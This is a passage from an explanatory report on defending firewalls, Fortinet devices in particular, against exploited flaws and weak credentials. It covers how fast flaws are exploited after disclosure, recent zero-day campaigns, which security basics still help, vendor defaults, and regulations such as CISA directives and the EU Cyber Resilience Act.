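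A firm with a single FortiGate has no such link and needn't worry about this flaw. A firm still running FortiOS 7.0 has to move to a newer version, because Fortinet isn't fixing the flaw in 7.0.

On 11 November Fortinet listed none of the flaws as exploited. 0dayNews' *Fortinet Vulnerabilities & Exploited CVEs (32 on CISA KEV)* showed on 21 November that the latest Fortinet entry in CISA's public catalogue of known exploited flaws dated from 16 October. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026) describes the ten flaws that CISA added on 25 November, none of them in a Fortinet product. Three days later, a social media post listed by Intruder warned of public exploit code for CVE-2026-126259. The post isn't very reliable, because it also said that no fix was listed, although Fortinet had released one in October.

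None of this rules out attacks that have gone unnoticed, and exploitation may come later. Fortinet patched another flaw, CVE-2025-25249, in January 2026. In September, *Fortinet Code Execution Flaw Exploited in PivotC2 RAT Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported a campaign in which attackers were using it to install remote-control software on victims' systems.

### How long owners have to install a patch

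Cybernews reports that watchTowr said in September 2026 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had fallen from two weeks to four hours. The source is probably watchTowr's *AI-Driven Exploitation* (2026), which has the figure in its title and repeats it in an advertisement for the company's service. The article doesn't specify which flaws watchTowr counted, or whether four hours is an average, a typical case or the fastest case. For data, it refers readers to the Zero Day Clock, which tracks how soon attackers exploit flaws. The four-hour figure is therefore best treated as a slogan, though the time to exploitation is falling.

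The Zero Day Clock's figures also need care, because its average doesn't show how long an owner has to install a patch. The average was under 20 hours in April and had reached minus eight hours by 23 July, according to IT Brief UK. It can be negative because many of the flaws, more than 80% by July, are zero-days, which attackers exploit before the public knows about them. Installing patches faster can't help with an attack that came before the patch.

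Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* notes that the project counts only publicly disclosed flaws with known exploitation. This makes recent years look worse than they are. A flaw from June 2026 that attackers first exploit in March 2027 isn't in the data yet, so the 2026 figures contain only flaws that attackers exploited quickly. The article reports that none of this year's flaws lasted more than six weeks without exploitation, compared with about 24% of last year's. At least part of that difference must come from the missing late cases.

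CrowdStrike, a security company, published a clearer figure. Of the flaws that had public exploit code and that CrowdStrike saw attacked, 91% were attacked within 48 hours, and the fastest within 35 minutes, according to Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*. This figure excludes flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. Google saw only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 exploited, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. But the number of exploited flaws is growing, with Google counting 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month.

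For most organisations, how long they take to patch matters more than exactly how fast attackers can produce an exploit. The Hacker News (2026) cites Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, in which the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43. A firewall patched 43 days after the fix is released is vulnerable for far too long, whether the exploit appears two weeks after the release (29 days of exposure) or four hours after it (nearly 43 days).

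Patching within two days used to protect an organisation when exploits took two weeks to develop, but it would be too slow against an exploit developed in four hours. CISA now sets deadlines on the assumption that speed matters this much. It gave federal agencies only three days to fix eight of the ten flaws it added on 25 November.

watchTowr argues that many organisations can't simply patch faster. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on a machine that patients depend on. The company's answer is to block attacks on the network first and patch safely afterwards, and it sells a service that does this. Owners can do some of this without buying the service, by closing the management interface to the internet before anyone announces a flaw in it.

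### When the patch comes too late

The ransomware group Interlock began exploiting a flaw in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center, software for administering firewalls, on 26 January 2026, more than five weeks before Cisco disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 4 March. The flaw let someone with no account take complete control of the device. According to AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls*, Amazon's team discovered the attacks made before the disclosure by searching the records of its decoy servers. The team then had one decoy respond as if the attack had worked, and Interlock sent it instructions to download a program from a badly secured server that held the rest of the group's tools.

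Cisco later confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw, according to The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure*. For those five weeks, installing every update on the day it came out gave owners no protection against it. In February, Moses had put patching first in his list of fundamentals, but in the Interlock post he wrote that "even the most diligent patching programs can't protect you in that critical window" and recommended several layers of defence instead.

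SecurityWeek's *Cisco Firewall Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day in Interlock Ransomware Attacks* reports that the flaw was in the software's web-based management interface. Blocking internet access to that interface would therefore have protected an owner far better than a strong password, as with Fortinet's single sign-on flaws.

Once inside, Interlock ran a script that listed each machine's software and network connections and collected passwords saved in browsers. The group also changed its files from one victim to the next, so Amazon again suggested watching for behaviour, such as a script that saves details of one computer after another to a shared folder.

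AWS's post doesn't mention AI, and skilled criminals were exploiting unknown flaws long before generative AI. But AI could make such cases more common by making flaws easier to find. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* describes PHP2Shell, a set of critical flaws in the programming language PHP that went unnoticed for more than ten years. One researcher used AI to do in a week an analysis that would normally have taken a specialist team months. The researcher was on the defenders' side, but Moses reports that an Amazon decoy recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before they were disclosed, so somebody else had evidently found or heard about them.

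### Which basics help against an unknown flaw

The hardest flaws to defend against are those an attacker can exploit without logging in. Some basic measures still work against them, but others do nothing to prevent the initial break-in.

| Measure | Effect on an attack that needs no login | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a service to the internet | Usually prevents the attack from outside | Services that must stay open, such as the VPN gateway, and attackers already inside |
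| Segmentation | Doesn't prevent the break-in but limits what the intruder can reach | Rules that exist only on the breached firewall |
| Isolated and offline backups | Don't prevent the break-in but let the victim recover | Theft of data |
| Strong, unique passwords | Don't prevent the break-in but protect other systems | Passwords the intruder can read or record |
| MFA | The same | Systems that accept a password alone |
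| Patching | Prevents the attack once the patch is installed | Attacks before then |

Palo Alto Networks' firewalls offer the best recent test of the first row, because their management software contained one of the PHP2Shell flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that a suspected Chinese group combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 24 firewalls and a management server. The attackers first needed a management interface they could reach from the internet. The VPN gateway didn't have the flaw.

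Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that only about 0.02% of customers' devices had exposed management interfaces and were affected. Some of the others may have been safe because they ran unaffected versions or had the patch, rather than because their interfaces were closed. But the company said the risk was much lower where owners already limited access to trusted internal addresses.

Closing the management interface protects only against flaws in that interface. Fortinet also had a flaw in how grouped firewalls exchange messages, so owners need to check every service on the device that outsiders can reach. The VPN gateway has to stay open, so if it has an unknown flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in, the owner has to rely on defenses inside the network.

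Attacks on firewalls from another maker, Check Point, show what those inner measures are for. The attacks began on 30 October, about a week after the patch, according to Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor*. The attackers entered through PHP2Shell, installed a hidden program to keep their access, used a service account to log in to servers that each ran many virtual machines, and then wiped the files. If those servers had accepted administrator logins only from a bastion host, the attackers would have needed another way in. Victims with backups on an unplugged disk could restore the files however the attackers got in. The hidden program also tampered with the firewall's logs, so owners couldn't trust them.

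Segmentation can also keep an intruder from reaching flaws on internal devices. SC Media's *Three critical FortiSandbox bugs rated 9.8 actively exploited* reports attacks on three flaws in FortiSandbox, a Fortinet product that opens suspicious files in isolation to see what they do. Attackers needed no login to exploit the flaws, two of which Fortinet had patched in April. John Untz of the security company Bishop Fox said that in a well-designed network, only a few people and devices can reach the vulnerable part of the product. On such a network, someone with a stolen VPN password couldn't try the exploit.

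Some flaws disable one login check but leave another in place. ITPro's *SonicWall issues fixes for seven vulnerabilities* describes one that let VPN users skip SAML login and its MFA. An attacker still needed valid credentials for a different login method, so a password that nobody could guess or steal would have kept them out. This is a good reason to keep strong passwords on accounts that have MFA.

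Amazon's second claim is therefore too broad if it means the whole list of basics. Limited exposure, segmentation and offline backups protect best against a stronger attacker, because the owner doesn't need to know which flaw the attacker will use. Passwords and MFA are still necessary, but an owner who has only those is relying on the login page having no serious flaws.

### Do most intruders still log in with stolen passwords?

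Verizon's 2026 report found that exploiting flaws was the most common way in among the breaches it analysed for 2025, according to The Costa Rica News. This casts some doubt on a frequent argument for the basics, that exotic flaws are a distraction because most intruders log in with valid credentials.

The most common method can still account for less than half of break-ins, though. If, hypothetically, flaws accounted for 30% and no other method exceeded 25%, flaws would rank first even though 70% of break-ins happened another way. The ranking alone therefore can't settle the argument.

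Capable attackers also use easy methods when they can. Late in 2025, Moses described a years-long Russian state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure. Its operators had come to rely mainly on what appeared to be badly configured devices at the edge of victims' networks. They exploited flaws less than before, though they presumably still could. FortiBleed's operators weren't amateurs either, and they got in mainly with guessed and stolen passwords.

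Statistics on how intruders get in usually record only the first step, but many intrusions involve both a flaw and stolen credentials. In January's attacks on Fortinet's single sign-on, the intruders used a flaw to get in and took a file full of credentials. A later intrusion using one of those passwords would probably count as a stolen-credential case, even though a flaw had exposed the password.

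The share of break-ins through flaws would also rise if owners got better at protecting passwords, even if AI changed nothing. Suppose 100 firms a year suffer a break-in, 60 through passwords and 40 through flaws. If MFA prevents 50 of the 60, flaws account for 40 of the remaining 50, so their share rises from 40% to 80%. MFA would have halved the number of victims, but the higher share could be misread as a sign that attackers had given up on passwords.

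## Why the basics stay undone and who should fix them

Almost nothing in Amazon's advice was new. CSO Online called the campaign a reminder that neglecting the basics leads to break-ins, which security leaders had known for decades. It also cited a Palo Alto Networks study of 750 incidents, which attributed them less to AI than to weak authentication, poor visibility and the mistakes organisations make when they run too many security systems. Yet an attacker with little skill still found more than 600 firewalls with an open login page and a weak password.

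### What gets in the way

CSO Online asked CJ Moses why the basics stay undone, and he answered that "the challenge isn't knowledge". In his view, gaps in basic security build up because organisations have tight budgets, old systems and other business priorities. Fernando Montenegro similarly says that the basics aren't simple for a stretched security team.

These explanations fit some of the basics better than others. Replacing an old firewall costs money, and dividing up a network can take weeks. But changing an administrator's password is free and takes about a minute, so a weak password is more likely to remain because nobody thought changing it was their job than because the budget was tight.

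MFA can cost money. Fortinet includes two free tokens with each registered FortiGate and charges for more. A firm with two administrators and 60 VPN users could protect its administrators for free, but for the VPN users it would have to buy 60 more tokens or use a weaker method such as emailed codes.

Fear of breaking something may matter more than the price. Fortinet's *System administrator best practices for FortiGate and FortiProxy* warns that an administrator who limits logins to one network and then loses access to it can get back in only by plugging a cable into the firewall. A contractor three hours away would lose a day and anger the client. If the change goes well, nobody notices, so the contractor has good reason to leave a working firewall alone.

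Upgrades are similar. Fortinet's guide to FortiOS 8.0 tells owners not to install a version they haven't tested, to get formal approval from everyone affected, to plan how to reverse the upgrade, and to monitor the firewall for a full business cycle afterwards. This is good advice for a bank, but a firm with 60 employees, one firewall and no test network can't follow it, and may well put off the upgrade.

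Knowledge probably also matters more than Moses suggests. The heads of security who read CSO Online know what a management interface is, but the owner of a small firm may not know that the firewall has one, let alone that strangers can open it.

### What the victims have in common

If a lack of resources were the main cause, small firms should be over-represented among the victims. SOCRadar describes FortiBleed as focused on firms with fewer than 200 employees, and its figures seem to support this. About 46% of the roughly 21,600 victims whose size it could establish had between 51 and 200 employees. SOCRadar says these companies are large enough to buy a FortiGate but have no staff dedicated to detecting break-ins.

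However, most firms are small, so most victims would be small even if size made no difference. SOCRadar doesn't compare the victims with all FortiGate owners, which would show whether size mattered. Firms with no more than 200 employees made up 66% of the victims. If they were half of all owners, they would be about twice as likely to be breached as larger owners, but if they were 80% of owners, they would be only about half as likely.

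The attackers also ranked their victims by revenue, so they weren't specifically looking for small firms. About 1,700 of the victims had more than 1,000 employees, and 665 of those had more than 10,000. Organisations of that size can afford MFA, so Montenegro's explanation fits them better than a lack of money does. A large company may have dozens of firewalls and lose track of one at a branch office.

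IT services was the largest industry SOCRadar named, with 1,955 of 23,406 affected domains, or 8.4%. SOCRadar thinks the attackers probably chose these companies to reach their customers. That is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence for it. About 64% of the domains fell outside the industries SOCRadar listed, and IT companies may own more firewalls than other firms. AWS thought the attacker in its report chose targets by opportunity rather than by industry, even though some appeared to be managed service providers.

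### How one provider's lapse exposes many customers

A managed service provider can expose its customers even if no attacker is targeting the provider. Suppose a provider sets up 80 clients' firewalls from one template, which leaves the management page open and creates the same administrator account and password on each. An attacker who guesses the password can log in to all 80 firewalls. FortiBleed's admin3 account may have come from a template like this.

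A break-in at the provider also endangers its clients, even those with strong passwords and closed management pages. Besides its access to their firewalls, the provider may hold every client's saved configurations, a list of their passwords, and software that can run commands on all their computers.

The provider has weak incentives to prevent such break-ins. If closing and testing each management page takes an hour, the provider spends 80 hours on work that most clients never asked for and won't see. If it leaves the pages open, most of the loss from a break-in falls on the clients. They hired a provider because they can't judge firewall settings, so they will struggle to tell whether it has done this work.

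But providers can also fix the problem with less effort than anyone else who works on individual firewalls. A provider that corrects its template protects every future client, and one technician can apply the same change to all 80 existing ones. Teaching 80 office managers about local-in policies would take far longer and probably achieve less.

### The case for stricter defaults

Fortinet can reach many more firewalls than any provider. According to SecurityWeek, Fortinet says it gave customers detailed guidance when it disclosed the single sign-on flaws. Yet its software has long allowed owners to run a firewall with a weak password and no MFA. If many customers don't act on guidance, changing the software is likely to work better than repeating the guidance.

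A stricter firewall could refuse management connections from the internet until the owner lists the permitted addresses. It could also reject common passwords and require a second factor before an administrator finishes setup.

Fortinet has already imposed comparable rules elsewhere. According to LoginTC's *Fortinet 2FA requirement*, the company made a second factor compulsory on customers' Fortinet accounts from 24 July 2024 and planned to set up emailed codes for anyone who hadn't chosen a method by then. Fortinet's *FortiOS 7.6.7 Release Notes* (2026) also describe firewalls that, after a seven-day setup period, withhold full access until the owner registers them. If Fortinet can require registration for full access, it could presumably require MFA too.

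### What Fortinet has changed

The biggest recent change is a password policy for administrators, which FortiOS 7.6.5 turns on when the owner upgrades, according to a Fortinet support article. Administrators whose passwords don't meet the policy have to choose a new one at the next login, with at least 12 characters including a capital letter, a lower-case letter, a digit and a symbol.

This policy rules out the worst passwords, but "Password2026!" would meet every requirement, because the policy lacks the blocklist check that NIST requires. The settings in Fortinet's article cover administrators but not VPN users, and they leave off the option that deletes old SHA-256 hashes. Because the password change happens at login, an unused account keeps its weak password. If an attacker guessed that password and logged in, the firewall would presumably prompt the attacker to set the new one.

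Since version 7.6.1, Fortinet has also had FortiGates install patches automatically by default, but only within the same release line, so a firewall on 7.6 won't move itself to 8.0. According to the June 2026 release notes for 7.6.7, a firewall without a valid firmware licence can still receive these upgrades. This should help owners who let their support contracts lapse, who are probably also the least likely to install patches themselves.

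Fortinet has acted on passwords and patches, but it has done much less about the other two faults in Amazon's report, exposed management pages and missing MFA, which it leaves to its customers. FortiOS 8.0 came out in March 2026. *Fortinet's FortiOS 8.0 adds AI & quantum-safe tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists controls on the use of generative AI and support for newer encryption among its main additions. MFA is optional, and so is the setting for blocking particular login routes. In its guide to 8.0, Fortinet says only that administration from the internet is "generally not recommended".

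### The case against forcing customers

Stricter defaults can disrupt the people they are meant to protect. Hitachi Solutions (2025) warned Japanese customers that an automatic upgrade to 7.6.5 could unexpectedly force them to change their password. This is a small nuisance for most administrators, but a bigger problem for someone trying to fix an outage at night with a password that several colleagues share.

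The removal of an older VPN is a more serious example. Version 7.6.3 removed the usual "tunnel" form of SSL-VPN from FortiGates, and the upgrade doesn't carry the settings over to its replacement, IPsec. Fortinet told customers to switch before upgrading. Staff at a firm that missed this notice would lose remote access, and the firm might then turn off automatic updates.

Customers also have different needs, and a firm might have good reasons to administer a remote site over a public connection. A firewall can't always tell whether a port faces the internet, because it may sit behind another router. Fortinet lets customers turn off the new password policy, though it advises against this, and some will.

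Requiring a list of permitted addresses would resolve much of this objection. The owner could still administer the firewall over the internet, but only from addresses they had chosen. To reduce the risk of a lockout, the firewall could undo a change to the list after ten minutes unless the administrator logged in again from a permitted address and confirmed it. Some other network equipment already handles risky changes this way.

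Installed devices are a harder problem because a new default doesn't protect a firewall that stays on an old release, and owners who neglect passwords probably neglect upgrades too. Upgrading may also leave the smallest firewalls with less help. Fortinet removed FortiOS's "security rating" feature, which checks a firewall's settings and suggests improvements, from models with 2 GB of memory to keep them stable. These include some of the small models that a firm without security staff is most likely to buy.

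### Rules and their limits

Governments and insurers can pressure owners and manufacturers, but most existing rules would not have covered most of the victims in Amazon's report.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive BOD 23-02 (June 2023) | Federal civilian agencies | Close or shield exposed management interfaces | Doesn't cover private firms |
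| US directive BOD 26-02 (February 2026) | Federal civilian agencies | Replace edge devices that no longer get security updates | Allows a supported firewall with a weak password |
| British product security law (in force since April 2024) | Makers and sellers of connected consumer products | No shared default passwords | Doesn't generally cover business firewalls |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from December 2027) | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Secure default settings and security updates | Exempts most products already on the market |
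| Insurance conditions | Firms that buy cyber cover | Often MFA for remote access | Don't reach uninsured firms |

The first directive, CISA's *BOD 23-02*, is the most relevant to these breaches. It gives an agency 14 days after finding an exposed interface, or hearing of one from CISA, to take it off the internet or put a separate access control in front of it. A strong password on the interface itself isn't enough, which is a good rule because flaws in Fortinet's single sign-on later let attackers in without a password. CISA also scans for exposed interfaces and notifies the agencies.

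The government can mostly only advise organisations outside the civilian agencies. FedRAMP (2023), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, recommended but did not require that commercial cloud providers follow the directive. When FortiBleed became public, CISA could urge private owners to close their management pages but couldn't order them to.

BOD 26-02 covers devices whose manufacturers no longer fix flaws. Agencies had to report theirs by 5 May 2026, according to GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. They have a year to remove devices that were already out of support and 18 months to remove the rest, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. In *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security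 Centre encourage everyone else to do the same. But CISA hasn't published its list of unsupported devices, so a small firm has to look up its own model.

The British law requires each product to have its own password or let the user set one. Even if the law covered business firewalls, an owner could still choose a weak password such as "Password2026!". The law would mainly prevent shared factory passwords, which SOCRadar blamed, on rather thin evidence, for part of FortiBleed.

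The Cyber Resilience Act could do more, because it puts the duty on manufacturers and covers business products. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, along with severe security incidents. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings. The law doesn't explicitly require firewalls to enforce MFA or refuse logins from the internet, so its effect will depend on how regulators and technical standards define "secure". Customers outside Europe could benefit too, because Fortinet would probably find it easier to sell the same stricter software everywhere than to maintain a separate European version.

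Insurers can act sooner, and they have a financial reason to, because firms with exposed logins tend to file more claims. Many insurers ask applicants whether they use MFA, but some answers are wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company used MFA only on its firewall, despite claiming wider use. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case gave other firms a reason to answer carefully, but Travelers found the gap only after the attack.

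There is little public evidence that any of these measures changed behaviour. CISA must report on compliance with BOD 23-02 every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office, but the directive doesn't require it to publish the reports. Coalition found that most applicants had an exposed login panel, which suggests that the prospect of applying hadn't led them to close it, though some may have closed it afterwards to get cover. FortiBleed went on for months after Fortinet introduced its password policy, but SOCRadar doesn't sort the victims by FortiOS version, so its figures can't show whether upgraded firewalls did better.

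Defaults still seem the most promising of these measures, because they protect firewalls even when the owners do nothing. Directives and insurance conditions are more useful for firewalls already installed, provided someone checks them from outside, as CISA does for federal agencies.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Moses wrote that AI is "an equally powerful tool for defenders" because it helps security teams detect threats faster and automate their response. That may be true for organisations with a security team, but a firm without one has nobody to set up the tool, read its alerts or decide whether to let it disconnect users automatically.

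AI can still help such a firm with simpler tasks. An owner could ask a chatbot what a management interface is, how to check whether theirs is exposed, and what to ask the contractor. A more confident owner could give it the firewall's configuration file and ask for a list of risky settings. FortiOS can mask the passwords in a backup, and the owner should use this option before sharing the file with any outside service. Even a masked file reveals the network's layout, so sharing only the relevant part is safer.

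Attackers can tolerate more mistakes, however, because they have other targets. If a small firm follows wrong AI advice about its only firewall, it may go offline or expose a port to the internet, and it may have no one who can tell what went wrong.

Adoption of AI is also uneven. One attacker who learns to use it well can try thousands of firewalls, while each owner has to decide separately to use it for defence. The owners who most need help are the least likely to ask for it, since they don't know anything is wrong. They also don't need AI to fix the basics, because anyone could replace a weak password long before chatbots existed.

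AI therefore probably helps these firms most when someone else uses it for them. A managed service provider could have a model compare 200 clients' configurations overnight and flag every open management page for a technician to check in the morning. Fortinet's AI-assisted search for flaws in its own products helps even owners who don't know about it, as long as their firewalls install patches automatically.
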